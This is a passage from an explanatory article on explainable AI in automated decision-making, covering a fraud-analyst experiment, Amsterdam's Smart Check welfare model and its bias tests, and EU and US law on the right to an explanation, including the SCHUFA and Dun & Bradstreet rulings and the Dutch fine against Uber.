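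The researchers measured the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the purchase and that a wrongly blocked purchase costs 0.8 times its value. The second figure combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business, which is worth three times the purchase (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8).

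The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. The average times below include ten minutes for every case they passed on.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter (another attribution method) | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% |
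| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% |
| Data, score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. It did not significantly reduce the lost revenue, because the improvement came almost entirely from blocking fewer honest customers, which costs less than letting fraud through. Adding explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly improving any measure of their decisions. Real explanations did no better than irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

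Genuine explanations raised the share of decisions the analysts were sure of from 24% with the score alone to between 27% and 36%. The analysts rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower than the genuine ones, but being able to tell them apart made no difference to their results.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier study with the same analysts, reported that explanations made them more accurate. In that study, half the purchases were fraudulent, all mistakes counted equally, and the analysts couldn't pass a case on. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions and found no benefit from explanations, though they can't tell which change was responsible. Results from simplified tasks may therefore not apply to the job itself, even when the participants are professionals.

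The study had only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. By the end, they seemed to have become better at ignoring explanations. In later interviews, they asked for other kinds of help, such as information on how the highlighted features compared with the organisation's past decisions, and a screen that drew attention to the relevant data.

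### Amsterdam's explainable model

Amsterdam chose a readable model from the start for Smart Check, a system designed to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had made these selections until then. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors.

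The story comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran their tests itself and sent them the totals. The journalists had to trust these figures. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

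Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from its inputs, much as the loan score does. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the model showed which data had led to a label, and an employee would check each application it selected before a full investigation began.

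The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve. Its comments led the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project because it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

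The city ran its first bias tests in May. It had to decide what to count as bias, and the answer depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
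| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, while the last shows that its warnings were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then changed the weights of the training examples, which nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities but widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

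In mid-2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The excess of warnings probably arose because the city had set the threshold too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain, even with access to the model.

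The project's staff wanted about another year to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot instead. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

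### Why understanding the model was not enough

People who could read Smart Check's formula could see how it calculated a score, but not how its errors would be distributed among different groups of new applicants. The city found this out by investigating applications and counting the errors. The model had also learned from past judgments about which applications were worth investigating. The city admitted that these judgments were open to interpretation, and a readable model can reproduce such judgments even if they were unsound.

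The Participation Council's main objection was to the city scoring applicants for suspicion at all. The council raised it two months before the first bias test, so it didn't depend on any of these results. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do. Someone can understand every input and still hold this view, and making the model more accurate wouldn't address it.

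Supporters of the project replied that caseworkers were biased too and that nobody had tried to correct them systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory. But she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of applicants. Ending the pilot therefore didn't make the screening fair, but that doesn't mean the city should have automated it.

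The consultation let the council influence the inputs but not the decision whether to proceed. Even the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month set for its launch. The project ended because Groot Wassink expected political parties to criticise him over the results and thought they would be right. This is accountability in the full sense, and it depended on bias tests and on politicians with the power to object. The readable model may have made the system easier to examine, but it didn't stop the project.

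Other safeguards may not persuade the people affected to accept AI either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased trust in AI for welfare decisions and did not change affected people's basic rejection of it.

### Explaining as shared work

In these workplaces, people often built an explanation from what several of them knew. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that research on human-centred AI concentrates on individual users and neglects the organisation around them. He draws ten patterns of use from case studies of predictive maintenance, in which AI helps a company predict when machines will need repair. In what he calls keeping the organisation in the loop, specialists interpret the AI's output together, adapt their workflows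 and refine the rules for improving the system.

A bank could treat the refused loan in the same way, because explaining the refusal properly would take several people. The loan officer has heard that the applicant was changing banks in March, a colleague in charge of records can find out where the missed payment came from, and the analyst who built the score can say how much that payment counted.

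Managers can't bring this about just by issuing a rule because, as Herrmann points out, formal rules only partly determine what people do at work. Duke's hospital created a full-time post to help clinicians use Sepsis Watch and a committee to deal with their concerns. Allegheny's screeners had to improvise, so nobody corrected their mistaken theories about the score. When they sent in comments, they were often told why the score had been right, and some gave up. The caseworkers who investigated the families never saw the score, so supervisors found it hard to justify their decisions to them.

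This kind of work takes time. Herrmann presents his patterns as possible arrangements, not as proven best practice. Colleagues can also persuade each other of a wrong explanation, and the person with the most at stake may have no part in the discussion. Patients, for example, had no direct role in the design of Sepsis Watch. Its developers relied on an ethics review and on doctors' relationships with patients to protect patients' interests.

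All of these systems produced scores or predictions, and staff had to find most of the reasons themselves. A language-model assistant would supply reasons immediately. This could help a supervisor write to a caseworker, but it could also make screeners less likely to consult a colleague who happens to know that the father is in jail. Assistants may also take on different tasks. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes child welfare researchers moving from models that predict risk to tools that help workers build on a family's strengths. Field studies of such assistants would need to record whether staff follow the advice and which conversations and checks they give up.

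## Laws, court rulings and enforcement

The screeners in Allegheny County wanted to know how their tool worked but could not make anyone tell them. Courts and data protection authorities can order an organisation to explain a decision and penalise it if it refuses, so their records show what explanations achieve when someone has the power to demand them.

### When the law asks for reasons

*Accountability of AI Under the Law*, written by a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard, describes what US law usually requires of an explanation. It should let an observer tell how far a particular input influenced the outcome, by showing what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases ended differently. The refused loan applicant could ask for any of these.

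Explanations take time to produce, so the group thinks people can demand one only under three conditions. The decision must have affected someone other than the person who made it, it must be useful to know whether it was mistaken, and there must be some reason to suspect a mistake. Similarly, in US civil procedure, someone who sues usually has to offer evidence of wrongdoing before the other side has to explain itself.

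The last condition disadvantages people who know little about the decision. The applicant can't suspect a mistake until he learns of the missed payment, so he needs an explanation to qualify for one.

US law can also hold people accountable without requiring them to give reasons. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a badly designed product, however carefully it chose the design. Similarly, a bank that had to compensate everyone it refused because of a false record would have a motive to check its records, even if it never explained a decision. In housing and employment, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain. Using statistics first to decide whether an explanation is required would also suit the case of the bank that penalised people in the south of the city.

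### A right mentioned in the preamble

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the person has explicitly consented, a law authorises the decision or it is necessary for a contract. Where the contract or consent exception applies, people can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

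The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that scholars disagreed about whether people had a full right to explanation or only a limited right to be informed. Wachter and colleagues thought there was no binding right, and proposed counterfactual explanations partly as something companies could offer anyway.

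The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights it used, calling them a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

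The German court hearing the case asked whether calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision. The Court of Justice held that it was, provided the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise nobody would have to explain a refusal properly, because the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

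The same reasoning makes it hard for a bank to avoid the rules by having a loan officer make the final decision if she follows the score in almost every case. But the ruling did not settle how much the bank or agency has to explain.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient.

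CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her any more, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at her score.

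The ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her application, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

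There was good reason to want such a check, because the explanation CK had received seemed to be false. It indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what counts as meaningful information, whether that information must enable a person to contest the decision, and whether the person must be able to verify the information. In February 2025 the judges held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision came about and of its result. They reasoned mainly that the information is meant to help people use their right to express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

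An organisation must therefore describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data concisely and in an easily understood form, even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a description of every step of the computation doesn't satisfy this duty alone, since most people couldn't use either. The three-input loan score isn't complex in this sense, so a plain statement of its points might well be enough.

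The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A believable account of how lenders generally think would not meet it, and neither would a self-explanation that added reasons the formula never used. Dun & Bradstreet also has to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the result that led to the refusal.

### What a counterfactual would leave out

The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed a similar kind of explanation.

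If a court accepted any true counterfactual, the bank could still mention only income. Two other parts of the judgment make that harder. The explanation must let a person understand which of their data the organisation used, so the applicant should learn that his payment record counted. He can also demand a copy of the data under a separate right of access, which is meant to let people check whether their data are correct. The copy would show a missed payment in March, and he could have the record corrected.

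For this applicant, access to his data may therefore be more useful than the explanation, but he has to ask for it.

The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after CK's victory in 2019, and by then an explanation was unlikely to help her get the phone contract. The judgment did not end her case either, because the Court interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

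Other people may benefit more than she did. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit industry's representative body to inform it of the judgment. That November a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Neither event shows whether applicants now receive better explanations.

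### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled this out, because a country can't decide in advance how every conflict between secrecy and access should end. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

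This handles the bank's concerns about gaming well. The bank could show its exact weights to the authority, which could test whether the explanation matched them, while the applicant learned what the bank had recorded about him. He would have to trust the authority to do the checking, but someone outside the bank would be able to examine the score.

Some earlier rulings required less explanation. According to Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that a company had to disclose only the overall weights of its factors, not the weights behind the individual decision, and an Austrian court took a similar view. European courts have generally not required companies to reveal enough for people to recalculate their own scores. In the US, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted in 2016 that COMPAS could remain unexplained where the judge had separate reasons for the sentence. This condition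 protects a defendant only if the judge would have given the same sentence without the score.

### Three European laws

The GDPR overlaps with two newer laws. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, deals specifically with credit. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on AI systems that the Act lists as high-risk, with a few exceptions.

| | GDPR | Consumer credit directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
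|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the data, including a credit agency if the lender draws strongly on its score | The lender | The deployer |
| Who can ask | The person the decision is about | The consumer | An affected person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| When the duty applies | The decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The decision relies on a listed system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects |
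| What the person receives | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | A clear account of the assessment, including the logic and its effect on the decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| What the person can do next | Ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision | Express a view and ask for a review | Article 86 adds no right of review |

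For the refused applicant, the most important difference is that the directive's duty applies whenever automated processing was involved, even if a person made the decision. Under the GDPR, the bank could argue that the duty didn't apply because its loan officer made the decision and only consulted the score. The directive also requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances, so the bank could not rely on a missed payment that never happened.

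Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because it grants a right to an explanation only "to the extent" that other EU law doesn't already provide one. That wording might still let an applicant ask about something the directive doesn't cover. Article 86 matters more in areas without their own law. If a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading an AI ranking, the decision may fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, but Article 86 could still entitle the applicant to an explanation.

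People may have to wait to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, and that date may not have changed, because the article is one of the Act's remedies and not one of the postponed duties. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a deployer could argue that nobody can rely on it until the rules for those systems apply.

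### Reasons for refusal in the US

US lenders have had to explain refusals for decades, whether or not a computer was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The title of the paper by Barocas and colleagues refers to these "principal reasons." Lenders usually list no more than about four reasons, and don't have to say how much each one counted or what change would have led to approval.

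Such a list would help the refused applicant more than advice about income. The loan score has only three inputs, all of which lowered his score relative to the average applicant's, so a short list would probably include the missed payment. If there were 50 inputs, the list might leave it out. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets him get a free copy and dispute any mistakes in it. People learn less about the model under the US approach than under the European rulings, but the US approach applies whether or not the decision was automated, and the lender has to act without being asked.

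### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, finding that it had made unlawful automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and had told drivers too little about them (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed against the fine.

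CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said of the deactivations, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also considers the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

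Even if Uber had told each driver exactly which rating triggered the deactivation, it would still have been unlawful without the human review that the authority required. The published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two violations, so it doesn't show how much Uber was fined for the missing information.

Requests for information helped start the case. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped French drivers seek data about the automated decisions that affected them, and Sterling reports that this eventually led to the Dutch investigation. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL in 2020 on behalf of 171 drivers. The drivers used a right to information to bring their treatment before an authority that could punish it, a process that took six years.

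In a separate case, drivers took Uber to court themselves. Uber argued that people had reviewed its decisions, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found these reviews merely symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court also held that Uber couldn't use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. That October a court ordered Uber to pay two dismissed drivers €584,000 in penalties for its lack of transparency, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The payment didn't give the drivers the explanation they had demanded, and Uber would owe another €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

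The finding about symbolic reviews also applies beyond Uber. If a bank employs a loan officer to confirm every score but she lacks the time or authority to disagree, she doesn't provide real review. The Dutch authority took this position in draft guidance in 2025. Under that guidance, according to PPC Land, reviewers must have the authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. Kawakami and colleagues' observations suggest that this is hard to judge from outside, since the Allegheny screener who felt obliged to follow a high score was formally free to disagree.

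The fine is also not final. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under legal challenge. The rule behind the fine, Article 22, could also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

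### Legal reasons instead of technical ones

Górski thinks explanations of how a model works are the wrong thing to give consumers, however accurate. He distinguishes the *context of discovery* (how someone reached a conclusion) from the *context of justification* (the reasons that support it). People expect a judge, for example, to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them.

Górski compares a credit score to the opinion of an expert witness. A Polish judge may rely on an expert's opinion but isn't bound by it, and can't justify a ruling just by saying that an expert agrees. In his view, a bank likewise shouldn't be able to justify a refusal by pointing to the score. It should set out the relevant facts and the legal and contractual provisions, and give an argument that the applicant and a supervisor can follow. Górski calls technical explanations that consumers can't use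 a "regulatory fiction", because they comply with the law on paper but give people nothing to act on.

Some evidence supports his complaint. In research he describes, lawyers were unsure what to make of passages that explanation methods had highlighted as important, because they were used to facts and arguments. The legal experts consulted by State and colleagues had similar trouble with charts.

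Górski's remedy is riskier than his diagnosis because, as with the proposal by Babic and colleagues, a bank could offer good reasons that had nothing to do with how it decided. He suggests that a language model could draft the justifications from the facts of a case and the output of technical methods, with a layer of logical rules to limit invented claims.

The standard in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment avoids part of this problem. It rejects bare formulas, as Górski does, but requires an account of what the agency actually did. Under this standard, the bank would have to tell the applicant that it subtracted a point for a missed payment in March, and could add why it considers missed payments relevant. He could dispute the first statement with proof of payment, and the second by arguing that one missed payment is weak evidence about a borrower.

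Wasserman-Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) are more sceptical in *The Case Against Explainability*. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, supporting due process, confirming that a human being made the decision, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. The first three depend on how having to give reasons affects a human decision-maker. A judge writing a judgment may notice a gap in her argument and change her mind, but software that explains an output afterwards does not reconsider it. Automated explanations are good only at strengthening authority, so a right to them could do people more harm than good. The court-ruling experiment gives this concern some support, since explanations made people less inclined to appeal.

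The legal duty to explain falls on an organisation, whose staff can reconsider how it makes decisions. A bank that refuses credit has to record which data and which version of the model it used, so that it can describe the procedure it actually applied. To defend its claim that people review decisions, it needs evidence that they sometimes disagree with the score. Its staff also have to be able to say why a missed payment lowers the score by a point, and they may discover that nobody has a good answer. These effects don't depend on whether the applicant understands the letter explaining the refusal.

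This reply holds only if organisations expect someone to check. PPC Land cites official statistics showing that the Netherlands imposed fines in only 0.03% of data protection cases between 2018 and 2023. Dun & Bradstreet lost in court and still sent CK no further information. A bank that considers a challenge unlikely might decide that keeping careful records costs more than it saves.

### People who never complain

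Every case described here began because somebody objected. CK pursued a €10 phone contract through several authorities and courts, and a human rights organisation complained on behalf of the French drivers. These cases show what a determined person with legal help can obtain, but not what happens to people who accept a refusal, because those people leave no court record.

Many people may never contest an automated decision. In research that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them, according to PPC Land. Others may know their rights but think a small loan isn't worth a dispute. Collective claims can cover some of these people. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, published by Rechtspraak, a Dutch foundation alleges that Uber's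 automatic allocation of rides breaks the GDPR because it determines which trips and income drivers can get. Few drivers could detect this effect from their own rides.

A low number of complaints is ambiguous. If a bank refuses credit to 10,000 people in a year and five complain, its explanations may be so clear that almost everyone sees why the refusal was correct. Or its letters may mention only income, so people with false entries in their files try to earn more because they don't know about the errors. An authority could find out which by drawing a random sample of refusals, checking the files against the applicants' own records and comparing the reasons in each letter with the factors that determined the score.
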